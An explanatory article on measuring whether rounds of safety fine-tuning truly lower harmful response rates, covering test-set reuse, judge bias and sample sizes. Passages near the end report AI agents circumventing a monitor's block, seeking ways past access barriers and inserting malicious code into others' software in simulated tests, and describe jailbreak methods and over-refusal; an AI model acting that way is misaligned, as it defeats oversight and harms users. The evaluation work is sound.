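# How to Evaluate Whether Repeated Safety Fine-Tuning Reduces Harmful Outputs Beyond the Test Prompts

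## What it means for a model to have become safer

Safety fine-tuning is further training to make a language model less likely to give harmful responses. Each developer's policy defines which responses are harmful. Examples include instructions for making a weapon, help with fraud, and abuse aimed at a group of people. Developers usually repeat this training in rounds. In each round, they look for prompts that lead to harmful responses, train the model on better responses, and test it.

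Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 500 prompts before and after a round of safety fine-tuning, and the number of harmful responses falls from 30 (6%) to 20 (4%). The developer then has to make decisions such as whether to release the new version or tell customers that it is a third less harmful. It may be, but the drop of ten responses could also be due to luck, or to a change in which harmful responses the labelling software catches. Or the training may have fixed the responses to those 500 prompts and some similar ones, and left the model otherwise unchanged.

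### The training cycle

Before today's chatbots, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed the routine from secure programming and applied it to a classifier that flags offensive messages. They trained the first version on labelled Wikipedia comments. Then they asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe, collected 1,000 of these, retrained on most of them, and asked the workers to attack the new version. A worker could score up to five points for fooling the system. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

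With a chatbot, the developer corrects responses instead of labels, but the loop is much the same. People or a second model write prompts until some of them draw harmful responses. The developer then collects safe responses to those prompts or similar ones. Human writers or a stronger model can write them, or the developer can select them from the model's own attempts. The developer then trains the model, usually with supervised fine-tuning, preference training, or both. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like a set of example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. Finally, the developer tests several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training, or from different training runs) and chooses one.

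Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes this cycle for a family of small models. The company used both forms of training and scored every checkpoint for safety and general quality. It used those scores to choose which version to send to its red team, a separate group that searched for prompts that draw harmful responses. The red team's findings became new training data.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, automated nearly all of the repeated safety fine-tuning process. In each round, an attacker model writes prompts modelled on those that drew unsafe answers in the previous round, and the target model answers them. Two reward models, which predict how people would rate a response, then score each answer for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers go into the attacker's training data, and answers that scored well on both go into the target's.

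### What the harmful response rate measures

The harmful response rate is the share of responses to a stated set of prompts that a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels harmful. The rate describes only those responses, but it matters because it estimates a broader quantity. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that developers often leave that quantity undefined.

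One way to define a model's safety is by its true rate of harmful responses over a prompt population, which is all the prompts a claim is meant to cover, each weighted by how often it occurs. For a prompt p, let h(p) be the probability that the model's response is harmful by the developer's intended standard. The true rate is the average of h(p) over the population. Nobody can observe h(p) directly, so a test draws one response, or sometimes more, to each of a few hundred prompts and uses a judge's labels in place of the standard. The measured rate therefore depends on which prompts were tested, which responses the model happened to give and how the judge labeled them, and any of these can make it wrong.

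Test results are most likely to mislead when a developer picks prompts because the model failed on them. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 6% chance of drawing a harmful response, running the model once on all of them will produce about 60 failures. Running it again on those 60 prompts will produce only about four. The failure rate on the "known failures" will have dropped from 100% to about 6% without any training.

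The classifier experiment clearly shows a related distortion. Workers in the third round had to write messages that got past the second-round model, so that model scored zero by construction on the third round's test examples. Its predecessor, with less training, scored 32.1 out of 100 on the same examples. The scores are F1, which combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of messages it flags that are actually offensive. A reader who didn't know where the examples came from would conclude that the second round of training had made the classifier worse.

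Responses also vary at random. A language model normally samples its words, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the verdict from all 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. Some of those errors cancel in an average, and the judge caused some of the label changes, but 7.5% disagreement is a concern when the effect in question is two percentage points.

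Suppose the judge caught every harmful response before a round of training. If the model's harmful responses then tend to open with a polite warning, and the judge misses one in three of them, an unchanged harmful response rate of 6% will be measured as 4%. Ge and colleagues had the same outputs labelled by a reward model and by people. Over four rounds of training, the rate fell from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the reward model, a drop of about 85%, and from 17.2% to 8.0% according to the human annotators, a drop of a little over half. The reward model had also been used to select the training data, so the target model may have learned to score well on that reward model in particular.

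A judge can also apply a bad standard accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", a precise criterion unrelated to safety. A more plausible mistake is to equate safety with refusal. A model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero but is useless. Over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, therefore needs to be measured separately, with its own prompts. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), one run of refusal training cut unsafe behaviour from 26% to 0.1%, while refusals of harmless prompts on a test called XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

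### Four claims that a lower rate might support

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one. That is a description of the patients in the trial. To say that the drug will help other patients is an inference, and to call it superior is a further judgement, which side effects or cost might overturn. "The rate fell from 6% to 4%" is likewise a description. "The model has become safer" could mean at least four things beyond it, in roughly rising order of strength:

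1. The model gives fewer harmful responses to the same prompts. To support this, the developer runs the old and new versions on identical prompts under identical settings, draws several responses to each, and checks that the judge is about equally accurate on both versions' outputs. Nothing follows about any other prompt.

2. It gives fewer harmful responses to new prompts from the same source. This needs held-out prompts, which the developer has kept out of training and out of every decision made during training. Prompts drawn from the same source as the training prompts, and by the same process, are in-distribution. Ge and colleagues wrote about 2,400 prompts by hand and set 752 aside for testing, splitting them so that every pairing of topic and attack style appeared in the test portion. A model can do well on such a set by learning the house style of one group of prompt writers.

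3. It gives fewer harmful responses to prompts of another kind. Here the test prompts have to be out-of-distribution: from a different source than the training prompts, or of a different type. This is a matter of degree. For their out-of-distribution test Ge and colleagues used 2,312 adversarial prompts from a dataset that Anthropic, another developer, had built with crowdworkers. That is a new source, though not a wildly different sort of prompt. Dinan and colleagues made a bigger jump. After three rounds on single messages, they let workers attack the classifier inside a conversation, where an innocent sentence can be vicious as a reply. The average score went back up from 1.6 to 2.89. That is still well below the original 4.56, so some of the gain may have carried over, but a good part of it had not.

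4. It is safer in real use and under attack. For real use, the evidence has to come from records of what people actually ask and what the model answers. Attack needs fresh red-teaming by people or programs that can adapt to the new version, because an attacker cares little about the average. If each try had an independent 6% chance of success, fifty tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. At 4% per try the figure is 87%. A one-third cut in the rate barely inconveniences someone patient.

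The order is loose, and a model can do better on one kind of test while doing worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the developer's own results on several of these measurements separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, and it rarely over-refused. Adding the safety instructions used in Anthropic's chat service improved the handling of harmful requests in both settings, so a model's harmful response rate can vary even when its weights stay the same.

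### How a test set turns into training material

All of this applies even to a single before-and-after comparison, but repeated rounds of fine-tuning add another problem. Suppose the model still gives harmful responses to questions about forged prescriptions after the first round, so the developer orders more training data on forged documents. After the next round, the model fails on stalking, so the developer orders data on that. By the sixth round, no test prompt has entered the training data, but the developer has chosen the data based on the model's failures on the test set. Topics the test set omits have received no such attention.

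*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing held-out data can make a classifier look accurate even when there is nothing to learn. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst split the examples into a training half and a held-out half, and kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier and tested it on the same held-out half. Although the analyst had previously used that half only to check each attribute, this was enough to raise the reported accuracy to over 63%.

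Choosing a checkpoint has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose twenty checkpoints are all exactly as harmful as the old model, and each of 500 prompts has a 6% chance of drawing a harmful response. By chance alone, the lowest harmful-response rate among the twenty will be about 4% on average. The effect is smaller with real prompts, because they vary and many draw a refusal every time, but it does not vanish. A developer who uses the same test set to choose a checkpoint and report its score will therefore tend to overstate its safety.

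Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this goes on inside companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist complained that Anthropic, in preparing Claude 4, seemed to run the same tests on many snapshots of the model and steer training until most of them passed. A model released this way would pass because it had been trained until it did. One person who worked on Anthropic's assessment replied that this was a poor description of the release, but allowed that it was accurate for some "mundane" behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. Another conceded that there had been no "completely strict train-test separation", but said the team gave more weight to tests that had not guided training. The dispute was mainly about deception and hidden goals, and the two sides hardly disagree about ordinary harmful requests.

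There is decent evidence that reusing a test set often does less damage than it could in theory. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and chose the best of 30 training configurations using either separate data or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but often by little compared with other sources of noise, and it barely changed the ranking of models.

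Safety rounds probably fare worse, because writing new data aimed at the failures passes much more information from test to training than picking among 30 random configurations does. Also, the rankings held up because every model had the same advantage, whereas in a before-and-after comparison the later model has been tuned against the test set for more rounds than the earlier one. That is close to what Fregonara and colleagues call an unfair comparison.

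The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, turning the one just used into a validation set, which developers may consult freely when making choices. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative that requires less new data. Analysts query the held-out data only through an algorithm that returns limited, slightly noisy answers, which lets them reuse the same data for many more queries. If a developer does use new prompts for each round, it also has to run the previous model on them. If the previous model gave harmful outputs on 6% of the old prompts and the new model did so on 4% of the new ones, the difference may only mean that the new prompts are easier.

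## What developers' scores from round to round show

Ge and colleagues published a harmful response rate for every round of MART, which shows when the gains came and on which prompts. Microsoft published one before-and-after figure for its Phi-3 models. These results date from 2023 and 2024 and describe models that are weak by 2026 standards. Two system cards (reports that developers publish alongside their models) from September 2026 compare each new model with earlier releases but leave out the rounds in between.

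### MART, round by round

The attacker and the target in MART began as the same model, a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Ge and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 3,900 general examples of instructions and responses, but had not trained specifically for safety. To turn one copy into an attacker, they took the roughly 1,700 hand-written prompts not set aside for testing and paired those that shared a topic and a style of attack. They then trained the copy on these pairs to respond to one malicious prompt by writing another of the same sort.

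In the following rounds, whenever a variation on a successful prompt also drew an answer with a low safety score, the old and new prompts became a training pair for the attacker's next version. The target's answers entered its own training data only if they passed separate thresholds for safety and helpfulness.

The helpfulness threshold keeps bare refusals out of the training data. One prompt claimed that everyone in San Francisco was on hard drugs and asked for a tweet accusing a particular resident. The target called this a harmful stereotype and declined. Its answer scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the threshold excluded it. Another prompt asked about skipping taxes. The target explained that this was illegal, then suggested questions to ask an accountant about legal savings. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it went into the training data.

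The method varied slightly between rounds. In the first round, too few answers passed both thresholds, so Ge and colleagues added some that the target model wrote when a safety instruction preceded the prompt. In the last round, they drew several answers to each attack because one answer per attack yielded too little usable data.

The developers tested each version on two fixed sets of prompts and recorded how often the attacker's newest prompts succeeded. The safety reward model scored every response, and they counted any response scoring below 0.5 as harmful.

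| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 hand-written prompts (in-distribution) | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 2,312 prompts from another source | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Attacks newly generated in that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the 752 hand-written prompts, harmful responses fell from 236 to 36 over four rounds. On both this set and a much larger one from another source, about 60% of the total drop came in the first round. The fourth round removed only eight harmful responses from the first set and nine from the second, which could be due to chance. The evidence for *repeating* the training therefore comes mostly from rounds 2 and 3, which cut harmful responses from 116 to 44 on the hand-written set and from 348 to 169 on the other.

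Even there, it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of more data, because Ge and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of material in a single round. They did try other sources of attacks. An attacker that only imitated examples, and never trained on its own successes, wrote the weakest attacks and produced the least improvement in the target model. So it probably helped that the attacker kept adapting.

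### Which prompts improved

The second row of the table is the better guide to whether the training affected responses to prompts unlike those in the seed set. By the reward model's scores, the harmful response rate fell by 85% on the hand-written prompts and by 74% on those from another source, which suggests that most, but not all, of the gain carried over.

Human judges labelled responses from the original and final models, but not from the versions in between. By their labels, the harmful response rate fell by 53.7% on the hand-written prompts and by about 60% on the prompts from the new source, from 12.1% to 4.9%. The improvement was, if anything, slightly larger on the new source, so the automated judge may be the reason it appeared smaller there.

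Before training, the reward model flagged nearly twice as many responses to the hand-written prompts as people did; afterwards, it flagged fewer than they did. Its role in selecting the training data may explain part of that reversal, but probably not all of it, because it also flagged fewer of ChatGPT's responses to those prompts than people did (2.9% versus 5.7%), and ChatGPT was not involved in MART. Finding the other causes would require an audit of the reward model. Claims about safety should use the human figures, which still show a large reduction of about half.

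In round 2, the harmful response rate fell by about a third on both fixed sets, while fresh attacks succeeded slightly more often than in round 1. A developer with only the fixed sets would have seen steady progress. The attacker had changed along with the target, so the 31.9% success rate doesn't mean that the target had become less safe. The later fall to 10.2% may not mean that it had become safer, since an attacker can run out of ideas. But a model's score on a fixed set can clearly fall while the model remains about as easy to break for an attacker who adapts to it.

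Safety fine-tuning can make a model much more resistant to one kind of attack while improving its responses to other prompts only modestly. In a side experiment, Ge and colleagues ran the loop with attacks from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters which, added to the end of a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply. These attacks drew the most harmful responses in round 1. After one round of safety fine-tuning they were much less effective, but the target improved only modestly on the 752 ordinary prompts. The strings are ungrammatical and always come last, so a model can learn to recognise them without learning much about harmful requests. Testing only with such strings would have made the training seem more effective than it was.

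Whether a test set is out-of-distribution also depends on the model. The reward model classified just 0.7% of responses to the 2,312 prompts as harmful for Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model that had far more human red-teaming than MART. Ge and colleagues point out that a possible reason is that Llama 2-Chat's training data included the dataset these prompts came from. A table that ranks both models on these prompts therefore compares MART's results on a new source with Llama 2-Chat's results on a source it was trained on.

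MART's results support the claim of fewer harmful responses to new prompts from the same source fairly well. They give moderate support to the claim about prompts of another kind, since the second test set differs more in source than in kind. For both claims, the published rates have no error bars, and Ge and colleagues report no search for near-copies of the test prompts among the attacks the target trained on, although the attacker learned its style from the collection the test prompts came from. They also compared several settings for the score thresholds and don't describe using separate prompts to choose among them, but this probably had little effect because the results barely changed across the range.

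They also did not test over-refusal directly. On 480 ordinary questions about subjects such as education and relationships, helpfulness scores were 3–4% lower after round 4 than after round 1. Scores on 805 public prompts hardly changed. Questions like these would reveal a model that had become useless in general, but they are less likely to catch one that had started refusing innocent questions about, say, medication or knives.

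### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft's cycle for Phi-3 has five stages: assembling safety data, training, scoring the checkpoints, red-teaming, and identifying weaknesses to address in the next cycle. The red team worked independently of the people doing the training and took its categories of harm from company policy, which did not necessarily match the categories in the training data. Its members played two kinds of adversary. One was an ordinary user who asked outright for harmful content, in a single message or over a conversation. The other disguised requests in a simple code, pasted in well-known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), or started innocently and escalated over several turns. Software automated much of this, and the red team checked its scoring by hand.

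Microsoft tested its models from before and after several rounds of safety fine-tuning on a dataset of prompts that the red team had used. The later models produced 75% less harmful content on average across categories of harm. The company does not report how many prompts or rounds it used, or how uncertain the figure is.

This is evidence for the weakest of the four claims, that the model gives fewer harmful responses to the same prompts. Testing the next claim, about new prompts from the same source, requires held-out prompts, and these don't clearly qualify. Microsoft says it built some of its training data to address specific risks the red team had reported. It does not say whether the red team's own prompts went into that data, but even if they didn't, failures on them may have guided the training.

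The drop in scores can also be inflated if the red team wrote most of its prompts to break early versions of Phi-3, because those versions then start the comparison at a disadvantage. Microsoft warns that the percentages run high because the red team designed its prompts to draw harmful responses, but this warning is about the level of the scores and doesn't address the size of the drop.

The company also concludes that its repeated cycle dealt with many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. This is plausible, since a red team that tests each new version will find things it missed before, but the published comparison can't confirm it because it includes scores only from the start and end of the cycle. If Phi-3 behaved like MART, most of the 75% could have come from the first round.

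Microsoft used public benchmarks throughout the process to compare candidates for release, so their scores don't supply the missing independent evidence. One of them, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The smallest Phi-3 model refused 75% of the unsafe prompts and 23% of the safe ones, while Meta's Llama 3 8B refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the safe ones. Some of Phi-3's reduction in harmful content may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse.

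The cycle also did not stop every attack. When the red team tested a later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Chinese, it typically refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks. But a role-playing strategy spread over several turns still got the model to produce violent and sexual content, hate speech and fake news in all four languages.

### What recent system cards report

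To interpret a lower harmful response rate, a reader needs to know where the prompts came from, how many responses the developer collected, how uncertain the result is, and whether the test prompts or similar ones influenced training. Recent system cards cover some of this well, but they compare finished models, which may differ in many ways besides their safety fine-tuning.

The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Converted into harmful response rates, the results for models without any added instructions are 5.3% for Fable 5.1, 3.7% for Claude Opus 5 (the previous release) and 2.9% for Claude Mythos 5. With the instructions used in Anthropic's chat service, Fable 5.1 has a lower rate than Opus 5, at 0.5% compared with 1.5%.

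Anthropic also explains the 5.3%. Most of the gap with Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then offer practical detail on a related subject as harm reduction. In one case it declined to give a dose for injection, then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use. Readers who disagree with that standard can give the regression less weight.

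The statistical reporting is less complete. The results have margins of ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 and ±0.16 for Opus 5, but Anthropic does not explain alongside the results what the margins represent or how many prompts were used, and refers readers to the Opus 5 card for most of the method. The gap between the two models is more than twice the wider margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the tests that use whole conversations, the influence operations test has a stated size of 16 scenarios, with ten conversations generated from each. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 54% of the time, each with a margin of 14 points. Anthropic sensibly calls the two models comparable in this area.

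The discussion of these results does not cover whether the test prompts, or failures on them, guided training. It also lacks a baseline that would isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. Anthropic mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards. Running the same prompts on that version would show much more directly what the safety training changed, but the tables of harmful requests include only released models.

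Comparisons over a longer period are difficult because the tests keep changing. Anthropic warns that scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the tests, and it gives new scores for the older models alongside the new one. This keeps each comparison fair, but a reader can't join the numbers from successive cards into one series. The written summaries can't replace such a series, because several declines, each too small to call a difference, could add up to a large one. In its card for Opus 5, for example, Anthropic describes the model as performing comparably to Opus 4.8. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports results comparable to those of Sonnet 4.6, along with changes to the test on tracking and surveillance. New versions also come quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the card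 for 5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail about where its prompts came from. For the main safety test, OpenAI built conversations from difficult examples of real use, focusing on cases where its existing models had fallen short. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary traffic. Choosing prompts this way can also put the older models at a disadvantage, as it may have in the Phi-3 comparison.

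OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its test of known jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the company expects the earlier models to score badly. Half the prompts come from an attacker that supplied no training data, to check whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on. OpenAI reports the results with 95% confidence intervals. Including the separate attacker clearly improves on the Phi-3 report, because it separates at least some of the test from the training. The older models are still at a disadvantage, since this attacker's prompts were also written to defeat them.

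The most explicit statements about overlap between tests and training concern how Astra behaves as an agent using software tools, rather than how it responds to harmful requests. OpenAI built several of these agent tests after training had finished, so their results could not have influenced training. In one test, a second model has just blocked a risky command. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI clarified which tests were built after training six days after it first published the card. Without that clarification, readers could not have distinguished these results from scores on a test that had shaped the model.

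Even a perfect score on a test built after training covers only the situations in that test. The UK AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 runs where the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

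## How many prompts and repeated responses are needed

Suppose again that a model gave 30 harmful responses to 500 prompts before a round of safety fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. To see whether chance could explain the drop, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance, to get a number called z. If the model had not changed, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty, so a value inside that range is weak evidence of a change. Here the drop is 2 percentage points and its standard error is 1.4 points, so z is about 1.5. With 400 prompts, the same rates would give 24 harmful responses before and 16 after, and z would be about 1.3.

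A test this small would usually miss a real improvement of this size, so the result doesn't mean the training failed. If the true rate fell from 6% to 4%, a developer would need about 1,860 prompts per version, with one response to each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (known as 80% power, the usual target). With 500 prompts per version, the chance is about 30%.

The last round of MART has the same problem. Harmful responses to the 752 hand-written prompts fell from 44 to 36, or from 5.85% to 4.79%, for a z of about 0.9. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of 3.3 percentage points to a rise of 1.2. Reliably detecting a drop of the measured size would take roughly 7,000 prompts per version. The drop over rounds 2 and 3 is much more convincing, with a z of about 6.

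These calculations assume that the two versions answered different prompts and that each prompt was drawn independently. The comparison is usually more precise than calculated if both versions answered the same prompts, but it is less precise if many of the prompts resemble each other.

### Variation between prompts and between responses

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test prompts as a random sample from a much larger population and splits the resulting uncertainty into two parts. Let h(p) again be the probability that the model's response to prompt p is harmful. The first part comes from V, the variance of h(p) across the population. The second comes from W, the average over all prompts of h(p) × (1 − h(p)), which is the variance among responses to a single prompt.

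Now suppose a developer draws n prompts and collects k responses to each. Averaging the k responses divides W by k. It does nothing to V, because all k responses share the same prompt. Averaging over n independent prompts then divides both parts by n:

standard error = √((V + W/k) / n)

With one response per prompt, V + W equals r(1 − r), where r is the overall harmful response rate, so the formula becomes the usual √(r(1 − r)/n).

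In a hypothetical population where one prompt in ten draws a harmful response 60% of the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is 6%. The variance between prompts, V, is 0.0324, and the average variance within prompts, W, is 0.024. One response to each of 500 prompts gives a standard error of 1.06 percentage points. Ten responses to each, or 5,000 in total, reduce it to 0.83, and further responses could not bring it below 0.80. One response to each of 1,000 prompts gives 0.75. Doubling the number of prompts therefore reduces the standard error more than unlimited repetition would, and it takes a fifth as many responses as the ten-response test.

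The relative sizes of V and W depend on the prompts. In Miller's example, where h(p) is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, sampling two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More responses can't cut it by more than two thirds. Safety tests often contain many prompts that a model refuses every time, so a developer should estimate V and W from a small trial run before choosing the number of prompts and responses per prompt.

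Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most likely next word, which removes the variation between responses. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model that way. In the simple population, suppose temperature zero gave each prompt whichever outcome was more likely at the normal temperature. The one prompt in ten with a 60% chance of a harmful response would then always produce one, and the measured rate would be 10% instead of 6%. If training lowered that chance to 40%, the measured rate would fall to zero, but the rate for users at the normal temperature would fall only to 4%.

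### Comparing both versions on the same prompts

When both versions answer the same prompts, an analyst can subtract the old result from the new one for each prompt and analyze the differences. This paired comparison removes much of the chance variation from drawing an easy or hard set of prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

The totals of 30 and 20 don't contain enough information for this. Suppose 15 of the 500 prompts drew harmful responses from both versions. Then responses improved on 15 prompts and got worse on 5. McNemar's test, one of several in the free software package *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), ignores the prompts whose result stayed the same and calculates how often 20 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5. That happens about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of an improvement. But if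 only 5 prompts drew harmful responses from both versions, the split is 25 to 15, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if developers publish only the two totals.

Pairing also makes repeated responses more valuable. Suppose training lowers the rate in the simple population from 6% to 4%, and consider two ways it could do so. It might have an even effect, lowering the chance of a harmful response from 60% to 40% on every vulnerable prompt. Or it might have an uneven effect, fixing a third of the vulnerable prompts completely and leaving the rest at 60%. For a paired test with 80% power, Miller's formula gives the number of prompts as

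n = 7.85 × (D + W₁/k + W₂/k) / d²

where D is the variance across prompts of the true change in h(p), W₁ and W₂ are the values of W for the old and new versions, and d is the change in the overall rate. The factor 7.85 comes from the 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for false alarms.

| Test design | Prompts needed, even effect | Prompts needed, uneven effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each version, one response | 1,860 | 1,860 |
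| Same prompts, one response | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Same prompts, ten responses | 165 | 306 |
| Same prompts, unlimited responses | 71 | 228 |

Repeating each prompt averages out random variation between responses, but not real differences in how much fine-tuning helped on each prompt. The more uneven the effect is across prompts, the more prompts a developer needs. Safety fine-tuning aimed at particular failures is probably closer to the uneven case. The last row is a mathematical limit and would be a poor plan, because a set of 71 prompts would contain only about seven vulnerable ones, too few for the formula to be reliable, let alone for the test to cover a range of topics.

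### Paraphrases count as one cluster

Writing each of 100 questions in five ways produces 500 prompts, but the extra wordings add less information than new questions would. A model that refuses one request to forge a prescription will probably refuse the other four versions. Statisticians call each group of related prompts a cluster. If each cluster has m prompts and the correlation between results within a cluster is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times as large, so the 500 prompts give an average about as precise as 167 independent ones would.

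The usual remedy is to treat the question as the unit of analysis. An analyst can average the results for each question first, or estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their wordings. Miller applied a correction of this kind to results from Anthropic's models. The standard error tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled on a set of maths problems translated into several languages. A safety test that repeats its prompts in seven languages is likely to have a similar problem.

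Conversations generated from one scenario also form a cluster. Anthropic's test on influence operations produced 160 conversations from 16 scenarios, so its precision could be closer to that of 16 observations than 160. Large trial counts can mislead in the same way. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran 86,496 trials of AI agents that write and run code, but these covered 51 combinations of a model and the software around it, and only 212 risky tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code caused harm on 20.9% of the tasks that counted, and with so few tasks the margin of error could be as much as five or six points either way.

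### What repeated responses reveal

Even where repeated responses add little precision to the overall rate, they show which prompts a model handles inconsistently. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, but that figure mixes four temperatures. When the temperature was fixed and the majority label came from five responses, a single response matched it 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three responses raised the rate at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These percentages are slightly too high because the small samples came from the same responses that set the majority label.

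The inconsistency was concentrated in requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Some of the inconsistency came from using three labels. Across all four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when partial answers counted as refusals.

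Majority labels shouldn't be used to measure a harmful response rate, though. A prompt that draws a harmful response three times in ten has the majority label "safe", but it counts as 0.3 in the average across prompts. One response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of that average, even though it is a poor guide to any one prompt. The 7.5% disagreement therefore doesn't mean that single-response tests get the overall rate wrong by 7.5 points.

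The same point undercuts the main conclusion of *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), which is that testing with few responses per prompt hid a difference in safety between models. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three responses per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

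But repetition makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Gemma's score of 0.978 means at most about 4% of its responses failed in the short test, since even the mildest failure cost half a point. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 4% to 19.5% on the same prompts, so something else probably changed between the two tests, such as the judging or the exact set of prompts. A shorter paper on the same study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), gives the number of prompts as about 225, which doesn't settle the matter. The more useful finding is that the estimated failure rates stabilized after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and further repetition added little.

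Repetition changes the result when a test counts a prompt as failed if *any* response is harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model. With one response to each request, none of their three judging methods flagged any response. They then drew 100 responses to each unchanged request at their software's default temperature. A language model acting as judge found at least one harmful response for 50% of the requests. A cruder check, which flags any response without a standard refusal phrase, flagged at least one response for 100% of them. Some of the flagged responses were incoherent, and the researchers' informal reading suggested a figure of about 42%.

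Taking the worst of 100 responses also gives a judge 100 chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200 would flag about 39% of prompts at least once, even if every response were harmless.

### What zero failures can rule out

The 0% and the 50% that Nguyen and colleagues measured are compatible. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence after n trials without a failure. This is known as the rule of three. For 50 requests, the limit is about 6%. If the rate were 0.7% per response, about half of the requests would fail at least once in 100 tries, but a single pass through all 50 would still show no failures about 70% of the time.

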